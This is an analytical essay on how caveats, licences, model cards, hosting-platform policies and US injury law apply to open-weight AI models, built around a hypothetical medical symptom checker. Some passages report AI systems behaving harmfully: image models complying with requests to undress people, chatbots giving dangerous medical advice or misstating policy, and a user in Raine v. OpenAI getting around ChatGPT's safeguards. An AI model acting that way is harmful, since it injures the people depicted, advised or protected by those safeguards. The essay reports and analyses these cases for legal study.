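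### Why developers still restrict use

Despite these doubts, many developers support behavioural-use licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) argue in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that these licences let people share powerful models while ruling out harmful uses. They studied about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages must refer to the licensed models, so about 79,000 models came with use restrictions.

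McDuff and colleagues ran a free website where developers could create their own licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional restrictions. People made 308 licences there in 14 months, with little publicity. Different licences share many restrictions, sometimes in almost the same words, which should make them easier to understand and compare.

McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption, and the number of restricted models has risen. But the share may have fallen, because an earlier study they cite found that it had passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. The two studies may have counted differently. Still, Google and Meta, whose licences did much to spread use restrictions, have both since released open models under Apache 2.0.

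Adoption shows that developers want restrictions, but not that users obey them. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Programs can be used to find restricted models in public code, but not easily to find out how people use them. McDuff and colleagues suggest forums where people could report violations, and technical marks that would identify a model or its output. A mark might prove that the start-up had used the model, but someone would still have to find out what the start-up had used it for.

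A restriction can influence people even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may comply to avoid an expensive dispute, even one they would win, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts the law wouldn't enforce. But this mostly affects cautious users. A hospital's lawyers might reject a model because of a clause that a fraudster would ignore. The Llama 3.2 use policy also prohibits intentionally bypassing safety measures, with no exception for researchers who do so to test them.

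### Enforcement so far

As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, had not sued the people who used versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence almost certainly forbids this. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but he was enforcing public law, so the case did not depend on a licence.

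Developers have taken milder steps. OpenAI closed the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated a presidential candidate, which it could do because the chatbot ran on OpenAI's service. After the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies removed. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

Cost is one reason not to sue, but the largest developers could afford it. Henderson and Lemley suggest that winning could also hurt these companies. Many of them train models on material from other people's websites, sometimes against the websites' terms. A ruling that enforced a developer's terms could make it easier for those websites to enforce theirs.

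### California's required licence term

California has nevertheless passed a law that relies partly on licences. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain generative AI providers to put hidden labels in their systems' output so that others can identify and trace it. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to preserve the labelling function. If the provider learns that the company has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

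Henderson and Lemley warn that the required term will achieve little if nobody can enforce it. This criticism seems too strong for the duty to stop using the system after losing the licence. The Act imposes that duty itself, so it may not matter whether a court would enforce the licence as a contract. It is less clear what happens to someone who downloads an altered copy from a third party and never had a licence from the provider.

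The required term also covers only labelling, so a company could comply with it and still sell a dangerous symptom checker. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, because a statute applies to everyone and goes through a public political process. A developer alone writes its licence and decides whether to enforce it.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

Companies have a stronger legal position when they use contracts to decide who pays if something goes wrong. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) analysed terms collected from 86 generative AI products between January and May 2025. The terms of 84 products excluded or limited warranties, those of 73 were meant to rule out negligence claims, and those of 72 limited the damages a user could recover, in one case to $50.

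Seventy-five of the products required users to indemnify the company. In 60 of these, using the service could trigger that duty even if the user had broken no rule. Only two companies promised to indemnify users if a product's output infringed someone's copyright.

American courts generally enforce most of these terms between a company and its users, but Newman and Sawicki consider it unclear whether courts would enforce the broadest attempts to exclude all liability. Their figures cover products with standard public terms, not cloud platforms or products that rely on private contracts, so a large hospital group may negotiate better terms with its supplier.

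Open-weight licences often contain similar terms, but some of these need the user's agreement more than others. A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to decline to promise that its model works, but an indemnity requires the user to pay. The indemnity may well bind the start-up if it clicked to accept a licence like Tencent's, but it probably never agreed to one if it downloaded a copy from someone who had removed the licence.

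### The start-up, the clinic and the patient

In the symptom-checker case, a ban that appears only in the model card does not legally bind the start-up. If the start-up had also clicked to accept a licence containing the ban, the developer could sue it for breach of contract. The most the developer could realistically expect is an order to withdraw the checker, which would come too late for the patient. The clinic would owe the developer nothing under that licence, because the clinic's only contract is with the start-up.

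The patient isn't a party to any of these agreements. The start-up may have accepted a disclaimer and a limit on damages, but it could give up only its own claims, not the patient's. An indemnity between the companies doesn't reduce the patient's claim either. The patient also usually couldn't sue the start-up for breaking the licence, because outsiders can't normally enforce a contract unless the parties intended it to benefit them.

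The start-up could try to change this by making patients accept its terms before the checker answers. It could write those terms to protect the model's developer too, as ChatGPT's terms exclude several kinds of damages for both OpenAI and its "affiliates or licensors". A patient who clicked "I agree" would then be a party to those terms, and injury law would determine whether they could defeat a claim for heart damage.

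## What hosting platforms do with caveats

Whether a start-up has agreed to a model's terms often depends on how the host designs the download page. The host can let anyone take the files or make people accept the licence first. It can also remove models that break its rules, but it can't examine every model closely. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models in July 2026.

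### Cards, labels and gates

At a minimum, a host can display a caveat. Hugging Face offers uploaders a tool to fill in its model card template, but leaves the content to them. The licence label on a model's page also comes directly from what the uploader entered in the card, as Jewitt and colleagues explain, so a wrongly changed label looks the same as a correct one.

Uploaders on Hugging Face can give a caveat more force by requiring people to accept a model's licence and share their contact details before downloading it. This gate provides the click that American courts usually want to see, but it does not show what people plan to do with the model. Under an arrangement with Meta, Hugging Face gave access to Llama 2 only to people whose email addresses were on a list from outside the platform. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that Hugging Face did not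 verify the contact details people gave, and suggest that such gates may be little more than "friction theatre".

A host can also make a model harder to use without removing it, for example by switching off its online demonstration. Hugging Face considered this in June 2022, after the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on over 130 million posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. Kilcher had already used it to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and disabled the features that made it easy to run. Staff eventually blocked access completely, after finding no "licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used the model only for research.

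### Whom the hosts hold responsible

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) makes users "solely and exclusively responsible" for their use of the platform. They download models at their own risk and must cover Hugging Face's costs if their use leads to a claim, unless the claim arises directly from serious misconduct by the company, such as fraud or gross negligence. With similar exceptions, the terms limit Hugging Face's liability for free services to $50. This limit is meant to apply even to claims by third parties, who may never have agreed to it.

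Hugging Face's terms let it remove anything "at our sole discretion", which gives it the power to enforce a caveat but no duty to do so. The terms changed little in 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks platforms' policies, recorded a minor wording change in March, and the liability clauses were still there in May.

Hugging Face has been readier to accept moral responsibility. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff wrote that as hosts they recognised "the responsibility that comes with potentially amplifying harm". But the company expects more of uploaders. In a notice titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told the owner of a Space (an app hosted on the platform) that they might not control how people used it but were still responsible for keeping it lawful. This standard is reasonable, but Hugging Face doesn't fully control its users either.

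GitHub prohibits projects that encourage or support the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including its marketing, its links and its README, the introductory page that often serves as a model card. A caveat in the README could therefore help an uploader, but presumably not if the project also explained how to digitally undress people in photographs.

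GitHub accepts less responsibility for what people do with models after downloading them. It told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it could not detect misuse because it did not run the models, according to the regulator's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), a collection of letters from 2025.

Civitai, a marketplace for image-generating models, relied heavily on uploaders to identify risky models. If an uploader marked a model as representing a real person or a child, a moderator would review new images made with it on the site. Gorwa and Veale doubted that anyone making illegal images would volunteer for this review.

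### Judging a model by its stated purpose

Gorwa and Veale write that a host can judge a model by what its developer intends it for, what people have done with it, or what it could be used to do. Intended use is the easiest to check because the host can read the model card, whereas the other two approaches require monitoring or technical expertise. However, uploaders can hide their intentions.

A tool's stated purpose may affect whether GitHub removes it. The README of Faceswap, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video, ruled out "illicit, unethical, or questionable purposes". GitHub left it up, although some of the tool's developers worked on it through anonymous accounts, apparently because they expected misuse. In 2019, GitHub quickly disabled copies of DeepNude, which existed only to undress women in photographs, though several copies were still on the site in late 2023.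 Faceswap's disclaimer may have helped it stay up, but the tool also had legitimate uses, such as satire.

A host can also enforce somebody else's licence. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because the licence for the software behind it prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face later said the rightsholder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure.

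They warn that a host enforcing every licence must interpret whatever terms developers invent. They argue that licences enforced by the host are just a "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable" kind of content moderation. This is persuasive for a term as vague as "political activities", but a ban on medical advice would be easier to apply, at least to a model whose card advertised that it could diagnose patients.

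### Deepfake models

The best evidence on how well hosts enforce their own rules is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. It found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models that depict real people. People had downloaded them about 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters, small add-ons that teach an existing image model a new subject. According to online guides, someone with a suitable computer could make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

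The researchers also examined 15,349 modified versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded versions and labelled the rest by hand, using their names and descriptions. They judged that 2,081 were meant to depict identifiable people, and about 96% of these targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them (18% of its sample) and Hugging Face 197 (4%). The two platforms' percentages are not directly comparable because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA adapters.

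Hugging Face's policy at the time prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. None of the model cards Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent, so all 197 models probably broke this rule. Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, but only in what visitors could see on the site, so a model with innocent sample images could comply regardless of what it produced once downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues state in their summary that the models violated the hosts' terms, but by their own analysis this is much clearer for Hugging Face than for Civitai, which hosted most of them.

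Some uploaders added their own caveats discouraging sexual images, but described no technical measures to prevent them. Only 257 of the 2,081 models were openly sexual, usually because they depicted people known for adult content. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not test what the other models would produce. They also did not check how many uploaders broke the licences of Stable Diffusion and Flux.

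Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on photorealistic images of children much better. The researchers found no models designed to produce them, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. This suggests that hosts can do more when they actively look for violations.

### Removals and surviving copies

Civitai removed its models of real people soon after the study, mainly because of pressure from payment companies. In May 2025, its card processor stopped serving it. Days later, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones, because potential new payment partners required it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

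Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to researchers at the University of Zurich, but uploaders could retrieve theirs for a short time and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website identified each one. Moderators who relied on names and model cards could not have known what these models were for.

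Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still online more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media also found nothing in the company's policy that explicitly banned models of real people, so Hugging Face had apparently dropped or narrowed the consent rule that Hawkins and colleagues quoted.

### Apps on the host's own computers

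A host has less excuse for misuse of Spaces than for misuse of downloaded models, because Spaces run on its own infrastructure. For the campaign group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin selected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks in June 2026. They used a language model to read the code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for harmful content, and none checked users' requests. They then asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a computer-generated person, and seven complied.

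To find out what people wanted from such tools, they set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and a language model classified 73% of them as sexual. About 60% of all requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a child.

The test Spaces carried a notice telling users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to. Many people probably ignored it, though the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content without consent. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities after the audit.

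### Legal duties of hosts

Australia has gone furthest in making hosts enforce caveats. Since December 2024, it has required sites that distribute models to make uploaders take appropriate steps to stop their models being used to make child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. The sites must also act when they learn of violations. The regulator, eSafety, dropped several other proposed duties for these sites, including investment in new safety technology, after feedback that some were disproportionate or infeasible (*Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard*, 2024).

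Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety warned that Australians had used models from such platforms to make abuse material, some of it depicting real children. It must now enforce the new terms and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. The uploader still has a duty under the law as well.

GitHub denied that the rules for model distributors applied to it, arguing that it was not designed for distributing models and that its normal limit of 100 mebibytes per file was too small for most of them. eSafety replied that the rules applied if distributing models was one of a site's purposes, even if the site was badly suited to it. eSafety also believed that GitHub still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make abuse material, even though the original might be gone. GitHub still disputed the classification in its last published reply.

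California will impose a narrower duty from 1 January 2027. AB 853, its 2025 amendment to the AI Transparency Act, forbids hosts from knowingly offering a generative AI system that does not put the required hidden labels in its output. The law defines a host as any website or app from which Californians can download such a system's code or weights, even for free. Because hosts must act "knowingly" to break the rule, it may matter mostly after somebody complains. It also covers only images, video and audio, as LexBlog notes, so it wouldn't apply to a symptom checker that produces text.

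Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still online that day, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, and want hosts to have a duty to guard against it. They note that American and British rules require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, but removing an image does not affect the model that made it.

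Hosts mostly just pass on a caveat such as "not for medical advice". None of these new duties concerns medical uses, and the payment companies that pressured Civitai would have little reason to object to a symptom checker. If the start-up had downloaded its model through a gate, Hugging Face could show that the start-up had accepted the licence, but removing the model later would not stop the downloaded copy from working.

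## Warnings and disclaimers in US injury law

The patient in the symptom-checker case can sue the developer, the start-up and the clinic without having signed anything with them. These claims would fall under tort law, which varies from state to state and comes largely from court decisions. Judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement has legal force only where a state's courts adopt it. Minnesota, for example, had not adopted every rule, although its law largely matched the Restatement, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*.

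### Negligence, design defects and failure to warn

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that a company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent.

Suppose that 5,000 patients use the checker each year and that bad advice about chest pain injures one in 10,000 of them, at a cost of $500,000 per injury. The expected harm is $250,000 a year. If a rule that sends everyone with chest pain to emergency care would prevent 80% of that harm, the rule is worth $200,000 a year, and a careful company would pay $20,000 for it. Suppose also that the clinic's website tells patients not to rely on the checker, and that this notice prevents a tenth of the injuries. The rule would still prevent $180,000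 of harm a year, so the notice is a weak reason to leave the rule out.

In product liability law, § 1 of the Restatement makes a business that sells or distributes a defective product liable for the harm the defect causes. Section 2 describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted model file, and the seller is liable no matter how careful it was. A product has a design defect under § 2(b) if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect under § 2(c) if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

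Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the Restatement holds designs and warnings to a lower standard than manufacturing, requiring only that they be "reasonably safe". In practice, then, design and warning claims closely resemble negligence claims. *Restatement Third, Torts* recounts the controversy over requiring plaintiffs to show a better design, a requirement some states do not impose. In California and Florida, a plaintiff can instead show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

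### Whether a model is a product

Under § 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product is tangible property distributed commercially, or something else distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Services are not products, and courts usually exclude ideas and information too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might also be a product.

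The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

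The symptom checker is hard to classify because its harmful output was advice. The companies would compare it to the mushroom book. The patient would compare it to a faulty instrument, arguing that it had misclassified symptoms. The patient's comparison seems better, because the clinic used the checker to sort people by urgency rather than to give them something to read.

The underlying model may also be a product, but this is less certain. A downloaded model resembles ordinary goods in one respect, since everyone receives and keeps an identical file, whereas ChatGPT's users rely on OpenAI's computers. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that even ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

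Product liability may still apply to a model that is given away. Section 20 covers businesses that provide products without selling them, including to promote "some other commercial activity". It could cover a company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services, but probably not a hobbyist who uploads one for fun. Negligence law could still apply to both, since it doesn't require a product. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies a supplier's duty to warn of known dangers even to people who lend things or give them away.

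### When a warning is not enough

If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, comment l of Section 2's official commentary requires it to do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the commentary's statement that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a tyre with a prominent warning against mounting it on a slightly larger rim. The warning included a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. A man saw the warning but mounted the tyre on the larger rim anyway, and it exploded, causing permanent brain damage. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, he argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that its competitors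 already used. The court upheld an award in his favour.

Under this standard, the start-up would have trouble defending itself with a notice on the checker, because it could have cheaply added the chest-pain rule. The rule would have protected patients who never read the notice.

The upstream developer has a better argument. Under Comment l, adequate warnings are also normally enough when no safer design is reasonably available. The developer could have trained its model to treat chest pain as an emergency, but the start-up's fine-tuning might have undone that training, in which case the safer design would not have prevented the injury. The developer also cannot put a filter on a model that runs on someone else's computers.

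The patient might answer that the developer could have kept the model on its own servers and monitored how people used it. A court would then have to decide whether a hosted service is an alternative design for an open-weight model or a different product. It seems more natural to call it a different product, because many people want open weights so that they can run and change a model themselves. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) discusses consumer choice, including the choice of a cheaper but less safe product, as an interest that may sometimes prevail over safety. That argument is more convincing when the person choosing the product also bears the risk, but here someone else chose the model and the patient bears the risk.

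Some courts may still follow an older rule that favors developers more. Under comment j to § 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, a product that is safe when people follow its warning is not defective. If a court applied this literally to a disclaimer such as "not for medical advice", a developer could avoid any claim by forbidding the use that caused the harm, however likely that use was.

### Disclaimers and waivers

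Under Section 18, disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers by buyers do not bar or reduce a valid product-liability claim "for harm to persons" against the seller of a new product. The reasoning is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to give up such claims fairly. Courts in many states have reached similar conclusions. Brothers and Lau, in *Florida Court Declines to Find Exculpatory Clauses Preclude Strict Products Liability Claims*, report a Florida decision that cites cases from Colorado, Illinois, California, Indiana and Kansas.

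So if the start-up makes patients click "I agree" before the checker answers, the click probably won't defeat a product liability claim for heart damage. Naming the developer in the start-up's terms won't help the developer either.

The start-up's terms are more likely to be enforced if the court decides that the checker is a service, because § 18 would not apply. States differ on whether people can waive negligence claims in advance, but such waivers are especially unlikely to hold up in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to release it from liability for negligence as a condition of admission. California's Supreme Court held the release invalid because the hospital provided an essential service and the patient was in no position to bargain. The clinic would face the same objection.

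Section 18 covers injuries to people, so a disclaimer in the model's licence could still prevent the start-up from suing the developer over lost sales. Indemnities between the companies could also apply.

### Misuse that a company can foresee

A company can also argue that the injury resulted from misuse. Comment m to § 2 limits design and warning claims to uses that a seller could reasonably be expected to foresee. Under comment p, misuse and modification are relevant to defect, causation and the division of fault. Forbidding a use doesn't make it unforeseeable. The symptom-checker developer would find it especially hard to argue that a medical product was unforeseeable, because its model card named medical advice.

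Ignoring a warning can still count against the injured person. David Owen, in a treatise quoted by In Compliance Magazine, writes that it should ordinarily bar recovery if the danger was evident, if ignoring the warning was a substantial cause of the harm, and if the manufacturer had no simple way to remove the danger through design. More often, courts reduce the damages, which Section 17 allows when the injured person was also careless. If a jury valued the patient's injury at $200,000 and held the patient 20% responsible for waiting until morning, the patient would recover $160,000. But it would be odd to find much fault in a patient who did what the checker recommended.

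OpenAI has used a misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. OpenAI replied that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that the company also argued that Raine had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, and pointed to an FAQ page that advises users to verify ChatGPT's answers. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of trying to shift blame onto the teenager.

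The ban on self-harm supports this defence only weakly, because OpenAI had evidently foreseen that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times. The argument about safeguards is stronger, because someone who deliberately defeats a safety feature resembles a worker who removes the guard from a machine, though a court might ask how easy the feature was to defeat.

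OpenAI's reply is its defence, not a ruling. The case is part of the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group that a judge coordinated in February 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits filed in San Francisco in October will probably join the group.

### Component makers and expert buyers

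An upstream developer may get more protection from its place in the supply chain than from its warning. Under § 5 of the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component itself was defective and caused the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that sells a sound component and leaves the integration to an expert buyer is usually not liable.

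One decided case, about Teflon, closely resembles the symptom checker example. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used it in jaw implants, after warning Vitek that the material was made for industrial use and that DuPont had not established that it was suitable for medical use. The implants broke down in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. In *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many other purposes, Vitek had designed the implant, and Vitek's founder was an expert on materials for medical use. The patients could recover nothing from DuPont and little from Vitek, which was at fault.

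A developer would have some grounds for citing this case, particularly if its model was sound and the start-up's fine-tuning caused the error. However, if the original model already underrated the seriousness of chest pain, the patient could argue that the component was defective from the start. The developer would reply that a model can work well for drafting emails and badly for medicine, just as Teflon can be suitable for frying pans but not for jaw implants. Section 5 of the Restatement was written for physical parts and materials, and it is hard to predict how courts would apply it to a component that can be used for almost anything.

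In *Garcia*, Sewell's mother argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, whose founders had worked on a similar model at Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the founders' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not by itself make Google a component supplier. But the court let the claim proceed because she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided computing services without which the app could not have existed.

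The decision does not protect every open release. Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing an idea, because the start-up puts the weights themselves into its product. The decision is more useful for assessing how much a developer participated in integrating the model. A developer that only posts files online does little to integrate them, while one that helps the start-up fine-tune the model, or runs the finished checker on its own servers, does much more.

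A related defence lets a supplier rely on an expert intermediary to pass warnings on. Under comment i to § 2, courts decide case by case, considering how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass on the information, and whether the supplier could practically have warned users itself. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court added that a supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the intermediary. It ruled against an asbestos broker even though the buyer, Johns-Manville, was one of the most experienced asbestos companies in the country.

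The developer could not have warned the clinic's patients, because it didn't know who they were. But it would need some reason to believe that the start-up would warn them, and a start-up selling a product that its supplier had advised against has an obvious reason not to. Anonymous downloads make it even harder to justify leaving the warning to the start-up, because a developer can't reasonably rely on the expertise of a buyer it has never heard of.

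For prescription drugs and devices, § 6(d) normally lets manufacturers warn doctors instead of patients. It makes an exception where the manufacturer has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Even if a court applied this rule to the checker by analogy, the exception would probably apply, because the patient consulted the checker at home and no doctor saw the advice first.

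### Warnings to the people who use chatbots

In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia partly because of its warnings. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI. The company told the court that a notice below the text box had warned of inaccurate information, and that its terms required users to check the output and "take ultimate responsibility".

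*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court gave three independent reasons for its decision. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on four circumstances: ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the accusation as false. The general disclaimer was therefore only part of the court's reasoning.

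The other two reasons were that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage. The court counted OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors as evidence against "actual malice", which in defamation law means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility that it is. It also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Eric Goldman cautions in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that little can be learned from such a weak case, since Walters admitted he had lost nothing and did not rebut OpenAI's expert.

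Another reason not to extend *Walters* to injuries is that defamation depends on what readers understand. A warning to Riehl could therefore defeat a claim by Walters, but advice can physically harm a patient who only half believes it. Riehl could also consult the court document, while the patient could verify the advice only by seeing a doctor, which the checker had said was unnecessary.

A Canadian tribunal reached the opposite result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply he got was that he could apply for the discount after his flight. This was wrong, but the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that he should have followed the link, and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution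 Tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him C$650.88 damages for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

*Moffatt* is a small claim about money and doesn't bind American courts. But the two cases are reasonably consistent, because Riehl had specific reasons to distrust the answer and an easy way to check it, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own policy. A patient using a symptom checker on a clinic's website is more like Moffatt.

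American courts will soon have cases much closer to the symptom checker. In July 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company in October over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

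A company's promotional claims may weaken its disclaimers, because a court is unlikely to give much weight to a notice that contradicts the advertising. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The suits also cite dangerous medical advice and claims that the product is "trustworthy and reliable".

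### Caveats addressed to developers

All of these disputes involve companies that dealt directly with the public. A model card is addressed to the start-up, so it can't serve as a warning to the patient unless the start-up or the clinic passes it on. The card affects the patient's case in other ways.

The patient could use the card as evidence that the start-up knew of the danger, or could easily have found out, before it sold the checker. The card counts both for and against the developer, as it does with moral blame.

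Evidence that few people read model cards can help a developer whose card was poor. *Garcia* cites the Florida rule that someone who never read a product's warning can't claim that the warning's omissions caused their injury. If the start-up had never opened the card and a court applied this rule to it, the patient would struggle to prove that a better card would have changed the outcome. The patient could argue instead that the developer should have put the warning where the start-up would have seen it, such as beside the download button. A claim about the model's design would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone read the card.

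Developers of open-weight models might also deny that they owed the patient any duty, because they could not control the checker. Florida law requires a defendant to have been in a position to control the risk. But in *Garcia* the judge based a duty on Character Technologies' decision to release its app to the public, and open-weight developers make a similar decision. A court could still distinguish the two situations, because Character Technologies kept running its app after releasing it.

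### New statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, changes the available defences but not the rules on warnings. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is close to what Air Canada argued about its chatbot. The law would cover all three companies in the symptom-checker case. But it expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could still argue that the start-up had ignored its model card, and the start-up could still blame the developer.

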